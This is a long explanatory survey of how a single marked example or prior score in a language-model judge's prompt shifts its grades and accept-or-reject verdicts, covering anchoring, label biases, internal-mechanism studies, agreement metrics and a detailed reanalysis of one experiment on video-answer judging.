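# How a Single Example in the Prompt Shifts the Judgments of Language Models

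## Examples in evaluation prompts and how their influence is measured

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers a written request (the prompt) with text. Companies and researchers now also use these models as judges, which take a piece of work and some instructions and return a mark or a verdict. Much of the appeal is that human marking is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for the practice. Its strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

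Judges do three jobs. In grading, the judge gives one piece of work a score, say from 1 to 5. In ranking, it usually sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie, and many such comparisons produce an order. In screening, it accepts or rejects. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, studied a typical screening job, the first selection of research papers for a survey of a field. The model reads each paper's title and abstract along with the survey's eligibility criteria, and answers "include" or "exclude". In practice the jobs overlap, since a pass mark turns a grade into an accept-or-reject decision and two grades make a comparison.

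Written instructions rarely settle what separates a 6 from a 7, so people who write these prompts often add a piece of work that someone has already marked. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a grading tool that the company is now retiring, recommends putting examples of great, fair and poor answers in the judge's prompt. With a single example, a prompt might look like this:

```
Mark the answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness.

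EXAMPLE
Question: Why does ice float on water?
Answer: Ice is less dense than water, because its molecules
sit further apart.
Mark: 8

TO BE MARKED
Question: Why is the sky blue?
Answer: Air scatters blue light more than red light.
Mark:
```

The answer about ice, together with its score of 8, is the exemplar. A prompt with no exemplars is zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. Zheng and colleagues tested a few-shot judge with three exemplars: one in which the first answer was better, one in which the second was better, and one tie. When the two answers swapped positions, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 77.5 percent of cases, up from 65.0 percent with the zero-shot prompt. They still kept the zero-shot prompt as their default because the longer prompts cost four times as much, consistency does not guarantee accuracy, and the exemplars might introduce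 new biases.

Two years later, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) described a similar effect in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge scoring a financial advisory assistant, the scores of other, unrelated answers changed. They mention this only briefly and give no figures, but it prompted their wider study of how the parts of a scoring prompt affect the scores.

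### What else can stand in the prompt

Three other kinds of material turn up in judges' prompts, and discussions of "examples" sometimes run them together with exemplars.

A reference answer responds to the same question as the answer being judged. In the prompt above, it would be a textbook explanation of why the sky is blue. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes reference answers, which the judge uses to check correctness and coverage, from in-context examples, which are judged cases placed before the evaluation. The distinction is less clear in real prompts. The scoring prompt that Li and colleagues used labels its reference answer as worth 5 points, so the judge sees a score as well as the content. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), each exemplar consists of a question, its correct answer, a model's answer and a yes-or-no verdict.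 An exemplar can thus contain a reference answer to its own question, though not to the one the judge has to decide.

A prompt can include an earlier score without a worked example to go with it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a short block to the prompt that gave the attempt number, noted that the attempt was a revision, and listed a "prior score". Such details can easily end up in a prompt when software sends a draft back for revision and then returns it to the judge with its history attached.

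A prompt contains neighbouring unjudged items when someone saves money by submitting many pieces of work to be judged together. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports how a small open model, Qwen3-4B, graded one correct student answer under different conditions. The model graded it correct when it stood alone, partly correct in two random batches of 25 answers, and correct again in a third batch, each time assigning its verdict a probability of at least 85 percent. The neighbours start without marks, but by the twelfth item the model has already written eleven verdicts. These remain in its context much as exemplars would, except that nobody has checked them.

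A judge should use each of these differently. A reference answer is direct evidence of whether the work is correct. An exemplar indicates how strict to be and what to reward. An earlier score is evidence only to the extent that the earlier judge was competent and the work has not changed since. A neighbouring item should not affect an absolute mark, but ranking requires comparing the items.

### Anchoring in people

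The terms used to discuss concerns about numbers in prompts come from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each person answered, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune that gave a number between 0 and 100. The person said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people whose number was 10 and 45 percent among those whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

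Tversky and Kahneman named this anchoring. They argued that people start from an initial value and adjust too little. People can also produce the starting value themselves. When high school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median guess was 2,250. Other students saw the same product in ascending order, and their median was 512. The answer is 40,320. Each group had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

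The wheel carries no information about Africa or the United Nations, so any gap between the groups is error. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) applied this design to language models. The model plays a manager who must choose what share of a budget to allocate, from eleven options between 0 and 100 percent. In one version, the model is first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87 percent. The other version is identical except that it omits this question. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise drew their prior scores at random, without telling the judge, so that the scores were unrelated to the text's quality.

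Exemplars are harder to study, because somebody chose them for a reason.

### When a shift counts as an error

An example in a judge's prompt is meant to show the standard, so the fact that it moves scores is not evidence against it. Similarly, an exam board may give a new examiner a script that earned an 8 and be pleased when the examiner's marks drop by a point, because the examiner had been too generous. A shift is an error, or at least unwarranted, under either of two conditions.

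One sign of an example's influence is that the verdict changes when an equally valid example replaces it. Two examples can be equally valid without being interchangeable. An answer that deserves an 8 and one that deserves a 3 can both fairly illustrate the same marking scheme, and a judge might reasonably learn different things from them.

The answer being judged deserves the same score whichever example the prompt contains. If it gets a 6 after one example and an 8 after another, at least one of those scores is wrong, and the difference comes from the choice of example.

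The other condition is that scores move without coming closer to a sound human standard. This happened in a study by Ahmad and colleagues. When three of the four exemplars carried the verdict "accept", their judge accepted 86.0 percent of a sample of answers about videos, while human markers accepted 56.5 percent. The judge agreed with those markers no better than when the exemplars were balanced. Language models are known to tend to repeat whichever verdict is most common or most recent among their examples. By contrast, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that adding a reference answer improved judgments, raising the average accuracy of 11 open models against human preferences from 67.8 to 73.6 percent.

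These measurements depend on what counts as a sound judgment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a good task as one on which two experts working independently would reach the same verdict. Where experts disagree, a small change in a judge's agreement with one of them means little. Seeing earlier scores does not always do harm, either. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which earlier scores helped human raters with calibration when individual ratings were noisy.

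Examples may bring a judge's scores closer to human marks on average, whichever ones the prompt contains, while the verdict on a particular answer still depends on which examples are used. That is tolerable for someone measuring the average quality of a thousand answers, but much less so for the person who wrote one of them.

### Five answers, marked twice

An invented example shows what the common measures detect. Five students explain why the sky is blue, and a human examiner marks their answers from 0 to 10. A language model then marks the same answers twice, once with no exemplar in its prompt and once with the answer about ice as the exemplar.

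| Answer | Human mark | Judge, no exemplar | Judge, one exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Every score has gone up, but the judge's order from worst to best is still B, A, C, D, E. The examiner puts A below B.

In the formulas below, n is the number of answers and Σ means the sum over all of them. For each answer, h is the human mark, s is the judge's score without the example, and t is the judge's score with it.

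**Mean shift** is the average change in score, Σ(t − s) / n. Here it is (2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 5, or 1.6 points upward.

**Flip rate** is the number of changed verdicts divided by n. All five scores changed, so the flip rate for scores is 100 percent. But with a pass mark of 6, only C changes from fail to pass, so the flip rate for decisions is 20 percent. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts scores or decisions. For screening, Hida and colleagues add a net shift, which is the number of changes from "exclude" to "include" minus the number of changes the other way, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

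Neither measure uses the human marks, so neither shows whether a change in the scores is an improvement. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, a full-mark reference answer, about 46 percent of its scores on one test set changed, and those scores followed the human ones more closely than before.

**Mean absolute error** is the average distance from the human mark, Σ|s − h| / n, with t replacing s for the second round. It rises from 0.8 to 1.2. The "mean absolute deviation" in Li and colleagues has the same form but measures distance from the judge's own earlier scores.

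**Spearman correlation** compares only the order of the marks. Each mark is replaced with its rank, and d is the difference between an answer's rank with the judge and its rank with the examiner. For n answers with no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Only A and B are out of place, by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9 in both rounds. OpenAI's guide recommends an informal version of this test, which is to check that a judge puts known answers in the experts' order.

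**Cohen's kappa** measures exact agreement between two markers, corrected for chance. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected if each marker kept the same mix of marks but assigned them at random. In one data set in Ahmad and colleagues, the two human markers agreed on 85 percent of answers, but kappa was only 0.69. In the invented example, c is 0.12 in both rounds. Exact agreement falls from two answers in five to one in five, and kappa falls from 0.32 to 0.09.

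Plain kappa penalizes a one-point miss as much as a six-point miss, while **quadratic weighted kappa** penalizes larger misses more. It is 1 − (Q / R), where Q is the average squared gap between the judge's and examiner's marks for the same answer, and R is the average squared gap across all 25 pairings of a judge's mark with an examiner's mark. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 1.2 / 9.28 ≈ 0.87 without the exemplar and 1 − 2.4 / 9.44 ≈ 0.75 with it.

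| Agreement with the examiner | No exemplar | One exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa, exact marks | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Cohen's kappa, pass or fail | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.87 | 0.75 |

With the exemplar, the judge gave higher marks but was no better or worse at telling good answers from bad. This is a level shift, and it is unwarranted because the marks moved away from the examiner's. A teacher who wanted only the best answer would not notice the shift, but one who applied the pass mark would pass C, which the examiner failed.

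With a gentler exemplar, the second round of scores might have been 4, 3, 5, 7 and 8. The mean absolute error would then have dropped to 0.6, lower than with no exemplar, and the Spearman correlation would still have been 0.9. The judge would have matched the examiner's marks more closely while making the same mistake about A and B. This pattern also appears in comparisons with real human markers.

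## Theory and internal measurements of how an example changes an answer

### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in this calculation, and the prompt does not change them.

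An exemplar is therefore extra input to a fixed calculation. In each layer of the model, components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At the last "Mark:" in the prompt about ice and the sky, the model can draw on the instructions, the answer about the sky, and the answer about ice with its 8. Without the exemplar, the model might give the marks 6 and 8 probabilities of 40 and 20 percent. With it, the probabilities might be 30 and 35 percent, and the judge would return an 8. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the exemplar stays in the prompt.

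An accept-or-reject verdict needs only two of these probabilities. Ahmad and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion weights as their judge, and it returned whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher logit. Other judges write out their reasoning first. The exemplar can also change that reasoning, which is part of the text from which the model computes its verdict.

### What an exemplar could be doing

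One account is that the exemplar helps the model identify the task. The model was trained on many kinds of text, and the exemplar is evidence about which kind this is. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues formalized this in 2022 as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the examples to infer a hidden concept it learned during training. The ice exemplar would then be evidence that marks are whole numbers, that answers are short, and that one correct sentence can earn an 8.

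A less flattering explanation is that the example makes its own label more probable. Because an 8 appears where the mark goes in the example, the model is more likely to put an 8 in the same place for the next answer, whatever that answer's quality.

The third account proposes a mechanism, which *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) traces to 2022 work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads. These attention heads match the current text to similar text earlier in the prompt and raise the probability of whatever came next there. In the ice prompt, an 8 follows the first "Mark:", so these heads would raise the probability of an 8 after the second.

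These accounts can all be true at once, and induction heads may be how the model repeats the exemplar's label, but the accounts lead to different predictions. If the exemplar only identifies the task, changing its score from 8 to 5 should matter only so far as it implies a different standard. If the exemplar makes its own label more likely, a score of 8 should move the scores of both good and bad answers toward 8. If copying depends on a match, the effect should be strongest when the exemplar resembles the answer being judged.

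### Early findings and later corrections

The second account comes mainly from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), who studied OpenAI's GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 in *Calibrate Before Use*. Adding a single example lowered average accuracy on a fourteen-way topic classification task from 36.0 to 25.9 percent, and they found that such drops occurred because the model often repeated the example's class. They called this majority label bias because, when the prompt contains several examples, the model favours the most common label. They also found recency bias, in which the model favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews and then one negative, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. Lu and colleagues (2022) also found that the order of examples had large effects. The last bias they identified in *Calibrate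 Before Use*, common token bias, can occur without any examples. GPT-3 chose the category "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the two were equally common in the data.

A year later, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported a seemingly contrary result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six language models sixteen examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks, and by no more than about 5 points overall. Other changes lowered it more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. They concluded that the examples mainly show which labels exist, what the texts look like and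 how the task is laid out.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Min and colleagues drew each random label with equal probability, so the sixteen labels in a prompt were usually roughly balanced, and they measured overall performance rather than how often the model gave each label. A prompt with one example cannot be balanced this way because it shows only one label.

Later work has considerably narrowed the random-label result. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) chose examples similar to the item in question and found that random labels then lowered performance markedly on almost every data set, as the copying account predicts. This matters for judges whose software looks up similar past cases. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), performance dropped significantly when every example was wrong. When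 the researchers swapped the labels consistently and counted the swapped answers as correct, the models learned the new mapping in some tasks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about small models, tested with inverted labels for sentiment and for whether one sentence follows from another. How well a model can learn a standard that conflicts with its prior habits seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

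Liu's experiments come closest to the one-exemplar case because some prompts used the same label for every example. Each prompt held eight labelled descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". When all eight labels were "cat", six models with up to 8 billion weights recognized at most 12 percent of the dogs that followed, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. One of the larger models, Qwen3-8B, recognized 42 percent with seven "cat" labels and none with eight. Random labels were also more harmful than the 2022 result suggests. In a version with four animals, accuracy was 45 to 73 percent with random labels and 78 to 92 percent with balanced ones.

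Liu then used nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog", as if the labels shown were the only permitted answers. Judges' prompts usually state the scale, which should reduce this effect. The six models also had no training in following instructions. An instruction-trained Llama model in its normal chat format showed a much smaller gap of 18 points between balanced and identical labels, though another model behaved erratically.

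Some evidence also comes from larger models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, found that majority label bias in a sentiment task shrank with model size and with instruction training. *BiasICL* (2025) gave medical images to models that handle both pictures and text, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied the share of positive examples. The models made more positive diagnoses as that share rose, and the relation was mostly near-linear. So the biases reported in 2021 persist in weaker form, and the claim that correct labels hardly matter holds only for mixed, randomly chosen examples.

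### A margin and a bias

A simple model shows why a weak bias can have a large effect. Let m, the margin, be the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No" for one answer under a neutral prompt. It is positive when the judge would accept the answer and negative when it would reject it. Let b be the amount that the exemplar adds. The judge accepts when

m + b > 0.

Suppose b is 0.5, which multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.65. An answer with a margin of −0.2 goes from a 45 percent probability of "Yes" to 57 percent, so the verdict changes to "Yes." An answer with a margin of −3 goes from 5 percent to 8 percent and is still rejected. The verdict changes only for answers with margins between −0.5 and 0.

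A bias of this size is realistic. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. Although "N/A" contains no information about a film, the model rated it positive with a probability of 61.8 percent, which corresponds to a b of about 0.48. With another prompt, they found that raising the threshold for a positive verdict from 50 to 68 percent would have given 94 percent accuracy. The model could tell the reviews apart well enough, but the 50 percent threshold was too low.

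How far the acceptance rate moves depends on how many answers lie near that line. For a small b, the share that flips is roughly b times the density of margins at zero. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that the judge accepts half the answers when there is no bias:

| Standard deviation of the margins | Accepted when b = 0 | Accepted when b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 57% |
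| 1 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 84% |

The exemplar has the same strength in every row, but the answers in the bottom row are harder to judge, either because they really are borderline or because the judge is poor at distinguishing them.

Since a constant b adds the same amount to every margin, it cannot change their order. It is the accept-or-reject counterpart of a level shift. Psychologists have long separated the two things with signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence for good and bad cases, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is where the threshold sits relative to their midpoint. If H is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, F the share of bad ones, and z the function that converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

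d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

A judge that accepts 69 percent of good answers and 31 percent of bad ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. If an exemplar raises these shares to 84 and 50 percent, d′ is still 1 but c falls to −0.5, which means that only the judge's leniency has changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the related point that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish a more discerning judge from a more suspicious one.

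*Represented but misread* (2026) offers some of the best evidence on whether b is the same for every item, from models that decide whether a text came from an AI. In models without instruction training, stating what share of the texts came from an AI moved the log-odds by an average of 0.18 to 1.40, depending on the model, with a standard deviation across texts of only 0.08 to 0.33. Across a broader set of manipulations meant to bias the answers, 14 comparisons had no condition at ceiling or floor. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, and sensitivity in 3. However, a stated share differs from an exemplar. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) did study examples, and treated the log-odds as a sum of the model's prior leaning, the evidence from the examples and any direct push on its internal activity. This sum predicted how many examples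 it would take to switch the model's behaviour, and the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.97.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a fuller version for judges. The log-odds of a verdict combine the item's own margin, multiplied by how strongly the judge responds to it; the judge's standing lean; a shift that the prompt causes in all judges; and a further shift specific to that judge and prompt. This version still gives b one value per judge and prompt, so it would fail if exemplars taught a shortcut such as a preference for length, because b would then be larger for long answers than for short ones. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies this preference.

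Verdicts flip mostly near the decision boundary. Across 100,668 prompts with biasing cues, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that each further 0.1 of margin on the original prompt roughly halved the odds of a flip. But borderline verdicts are also unstable when the prompt stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on a chatbot benchmark, and 43.4 percent of the results with a margin of zero changed, compared with about 5 percent at the two highest margins. Measuring how many flips an exemplar causes therefore requires subtracting those that a plain rerun would have produced.

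Ahmad and colleagues suggest that showing the judge mostly acceptances added a bias to the "Yes" logit, which turned many borderline rejections into acceptances. They did not record the logits, so this is an interpretation, and it does not easily explain the opposite case. When three of the four exemplars were rejections, the judge accepted 58.0 percent of the answers about videos, slightly more than the roughly 55 percent it accepted with balanced exemplars. They argue that the judge already leaned toward acceptance, so a push toward rejection had to cancel this lean first. In the simple model, though, m already includes any standing lean, and a negative b should still flip answers with margins just above zero, so the lean alone does not explain the one-sided result. Perhaps rejections in the exemplars produce a much smaller b than acceptances do, or perhaps few answers had small positive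 margins. Recording the logits would distinguish between these explanations.

### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can intervene directly in an open model's calculations. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Liu did this with Pythia-1B, a small research model. After eight "cat" labels, the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.048 for descriptions of dogs. Copying in the attention activity of three layers from a run with correct labels raised this to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the correctly labelled run. Four of the model's 128 attention heads were enough to restore 88 percent of the difference. But switching off the heads that pushed hardest toward "cat" did not restore the correct answer, so other parts of the model must have the same influence.

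Liu also read provisional answers from the middle layers of a small Llama model. These answers favoured "dog" nearly every time, and later layers reversed this. Liu infers that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. That may be so, but the test items were all dogs, so a general bias toward the word "dog" in the middle layers would produce the same result. Even with balanced labels, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent in those layers to 49 percent in the final layer.

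The internal studies of anchoring give a model a number and then a factual question, rather than a marked example and work to judge. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment to six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, with questions about other groups of United Nations members, such as the South American countries. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0 to 100 percent and took the average weighted by probability, instead of collecting single replies. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, this average was 23 after the number 10 and 52 after 65. The median shift across the six models for this pair of numbers was about 7 points. People in the 1974 experiment shifted by 20 points, though on a different question.

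The second half of the study asked how much the number itself contributed, using a measure from the theory of voting. The prompt had four parts: the opening scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the number. Valencia-Clavijo ran all sixteen combinations, leaving missing parts blank. The number's Banzhaf value for a given answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the number joins each of the eight combinations of the other parts:

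β = ⅛ Σ [v(S with the number) − v(S)],

where S is a combination of the other parts and v is the log-probability of the answer. Valencia-Clavijo averaged β over all 101 answers and compared the high number with the low one.

The two measurements often disagreed. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher number raised the estimate in all ten tests, but its average contribution was smaller than the lower number's in eight of them. Falcon-RW-1B's estimates shifted by a large amount, 13 to 29 points, but the contributions had no consistent direction.

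The number must still have moved the estimates, since the high and low prompts were otherwise identical. The average over 101 answers can miss such a change. If a number makes answers near 65 more probable and answers near 10 less probable by the same factor, the average stays the same while the estimate changes a great deal. The study is more convincing on the shifts in probability than on their attribution, and its five questions per set of numbers are too few to rank models reliably.

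Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tried to find where anchoring occurs in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took ten questions on which models had shown anchoring, added noise to key words, including the number, and then restored the original internal values one position and one layer at a time. A value mattered if restoring it brought the output closer to normal. The number and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and no more than the words naming the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow. However, the method shows only that the output depends on the number, not that the number pulls the output toward itself. Information also moves between positions from layer to layer, so a number can still influence the output through other positions after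 its own position has stopped mattering.

A larger study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), has since qualified the conclusion. It tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families on 100 questions with nine answer options each. Before each question, the researchers put an irrelevant sentence that mentioned a number on a slot machine, or the same sentence with the number blanked out. They measured a margin much like m above, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that matched the slot machine's number. Including the number reduced this margin in every model. They then ranked the connections between each model's components by how much they contributed to the change. The most important connections were concentrated in earlier layers in the Llama models, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in middle and later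 layers in the Qwen models.

Low and high numbers acted through much the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5 percent were common to both, and a set of connections identified with low numbers accounted for the effect of high ones almost as well. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. A fixed push would produce this pattern, because it changes an answer more easily when the margin is small.

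The results transferred less well between versions of a model. For low numbers, the top 5 percent of connections in the basic Qwen model recovered 92 percent of the effect in that model. The top connections from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29 percent when tested in the basic model. Companies often retrain their models, so a map of the pathways in one version may be inaccurate for the next.

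## Experiments on accept-or-reject decisions

### Changing the verdicts in the exemplars

Ahmad and colleagues tested how exemplars' verdicts affect a judge, using answers that a video model had given to questions about short clips. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had no access to the clips. It compared each answer with the correct one and accepted it if it was a direct match or fell under what the instructions called "indirect context".

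The clips came from two collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. NExT-QA clips last 44 seconds on average, and the correct answers often run to several words. MSVD-QA clips last less than ten seconds, and the correct answer is usually a single word. For 200 questions from each collection, two people judged the video model's answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. They disagreed on 30 answers in one sample and 28 in the other, and Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, settled those cases. The video model's answers were the same under every prompt, so only the exemplars could change a verdict.

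Each prompt had four examples, all from NExT-QA. One set of examples had three rejections and one acceptance, two sets had two of each, and one had three acceptances and one rejection. The human markers accepted 56.5 percent of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5 percent of the MSVD-QA answers.

| Collection | Exemplars | Judge accepted | False accepts | False rejects | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
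| NExT-QA | Reject-heavy | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 73% | 62% | 0.93 |
| NExT-QA | Balanced, A | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 63% | 54% | 0.43 |
| NExT-QA | Balanced, B | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 68% | 62% | 0.78 |
| NExT-QA | Accept-heavy | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 94% | 24% | 0.84 |
| MSVD-QA | Reject-heavy | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 76% | 58% | 0.91 |
| MSVD-QA | Balanced, A | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 69% | 52% | 0.56 |
| MSVD-QA | Balanced, B | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 79% | 56% | 0.95 |
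| MSVD-QA | Accept-heavy | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 90% | 29% | 0.71 |

The last three columns are calculated from the error counts, taking the human verdicts as correct. Sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad items that it rejects. This is the usual meaning of "sensitivity" in screening, but signal detection theory uses the word for d′.

With the accept-heavy exemplars, the judge accepted nearly all the good answers but also about three-quarters of the bad ones. Its d′ stayed within the range of the other sets in both collections. There was a large level shift, with the criterion c (lower for a more lenient judge) falling by about 1.0 on NExT-QA and 0.6 on MSVD-QA compared with the balanced sets.

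The two balanced sets produced nearly the same acceptance rate on NExT-QA, but the judge made 82 mistakes with set A and 69 with set B. Set A was also worse on MSVD-QA. The choice of exemplars can therefore affect which answers a judge accepts even when it accepts the right number.

### Why the rejections had no matching effect

With the reject-heavy exemplars, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within two points of the human rate in both collections. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that exemplars can raise this judge's acceptance rate but not lower it, at least within the range they tested. They attribute this to an existing lean toward acceptance, but their figures show little sign of one. With balanced exemplars, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of the four cases.

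The additive model, in which exemplars add a fixed amount to each answer's margin, makes a prediction that these results can test. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve, and let Φ be the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. On NExT-QA the judge accepted an average of 55.25 percent of answers with balanced exemplars, which is Φ(0.13). With accept-heavy exemplars it accepted 86 percent, which is Φ(1.08). The extra acceptance in the prompt therefore added about 0.95 standard deviations to the margins. An equal push in the other direction would give

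Φ(0.13 − 0.95) = Φ(−0.82) ≈ 0.21.

The reject-heavy set should have lowered acceptance to about 21 percent, but the actual rate was 58 percent. For MSVD-QA, the same calculation predicts 40 percent, but the actual rate was 64 percent.

A lopsided distribution of margins could make the model consistent with the results, but about 60 of the 200 NExT-QA answers would have to fall just below the threshold and almost none just above it.

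The error counts also contradict a fixed push. If each set of exemplars added one amount to every margin, the judge would accept every answer under the stronger push that it accepted under the weaker one. On NExT-QA, the judge made 40 false accepts with balanced set A and 33 with set B, so it accepted at least seven bad answers with A that it rejected with B. It also made six more false rejects with A, so it rejected at least six good answers with A that it accepted with B. The exemplars must therefore have affected some answers differently from others, perhaps because some answers resembled an exemplar or because an exemplar showed how to treat a certain kind of mistake.

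All this makes it harder to attribute the jump to the label balance alone. Only one set was accept-heavy, and it also had a different mix of questions. It had one question about causes, two about the order of events and one descriptive question, while the other sets had two about causes, one about order and one descriptive. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the mix is an unlikely explanation, because acceptance rates differed by only about 9 points between question types. However, that figure measures how the judge treated answers to each type of question, which is little evidence of how exemplars of each type affect the judge when they appear in its prompt.

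The particular exemplars could matter even if the question types matched. An exemplar that accepts a vague answer shows the judge a lenient standard, which the judge could reasonably follow. The order could matter too, since Zhao and colleagues found that models favour the most recent label. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order within each set fixed, but the sets may still have differed in which verdict came last. They report correlations between the share of acceptances in the prompt and the judge's acceptance rate of 0.76 on NExT-QA and 0.79 on MSVD-QA. Without the accept-heavy set, the correlations fall to −0.99 and −0.06, each calculated from three points.

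A better test would use the same four questions in the same order in every prompt, and change the verdicts by swapping in good or bad answers. Repeating this with many groups of four questions would show how much of the 30-point jump comes from the balance of verdicts. The experiment shows convincingly that four exemplars can make a judge far too lenient, but gives much weaker evidence that rejections cannot make it too strict.

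### A single exemplar

Ahmad and colleagues also ran the full test collections with a single exemplar at a time, taking one from each of five draws. The figures they call accuracy are the percentages of answers that the judge accepted.

| Exemplar | Its verdict | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.1 | 77.7 |
| Draw 1 | Left out of the comparison by verdict | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| Draw 2 | Reject | 58.7 | 77.0 |
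| Draw 3 | Accept | 58.4 | 78.7 |
| Draw 4 | Reject | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| Draw 5 | Accept | 63.6 | 78.1 |

The NExT-QA results range from 53.06 to 71.20 percent, a spread of 18 points. Testing only the first exemplar would have shown a gain of 16 points over the zero-shot prompt, but the average gain over five draws was 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.126). On MSVD-QA, the one-shot average was 3.4 points below the zero-shot result.

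The exemplars labelled "accept" produced higher acceptance rates than those labelled "reject", by 5.08 points on NExT-QA and 7.41 on MSVD-QA. Ahmad and colleagues take this as support for their main result, while noting that it rests on two exemplars of each kind. The support is weak because the rates for the two "reject" exemplars differed by 5.7 and 12.0 points, more than the gap between the groups. On NExT-QA, one "reject" exemplar also produced a slightly higher rate than one of the "accept" exemplars.

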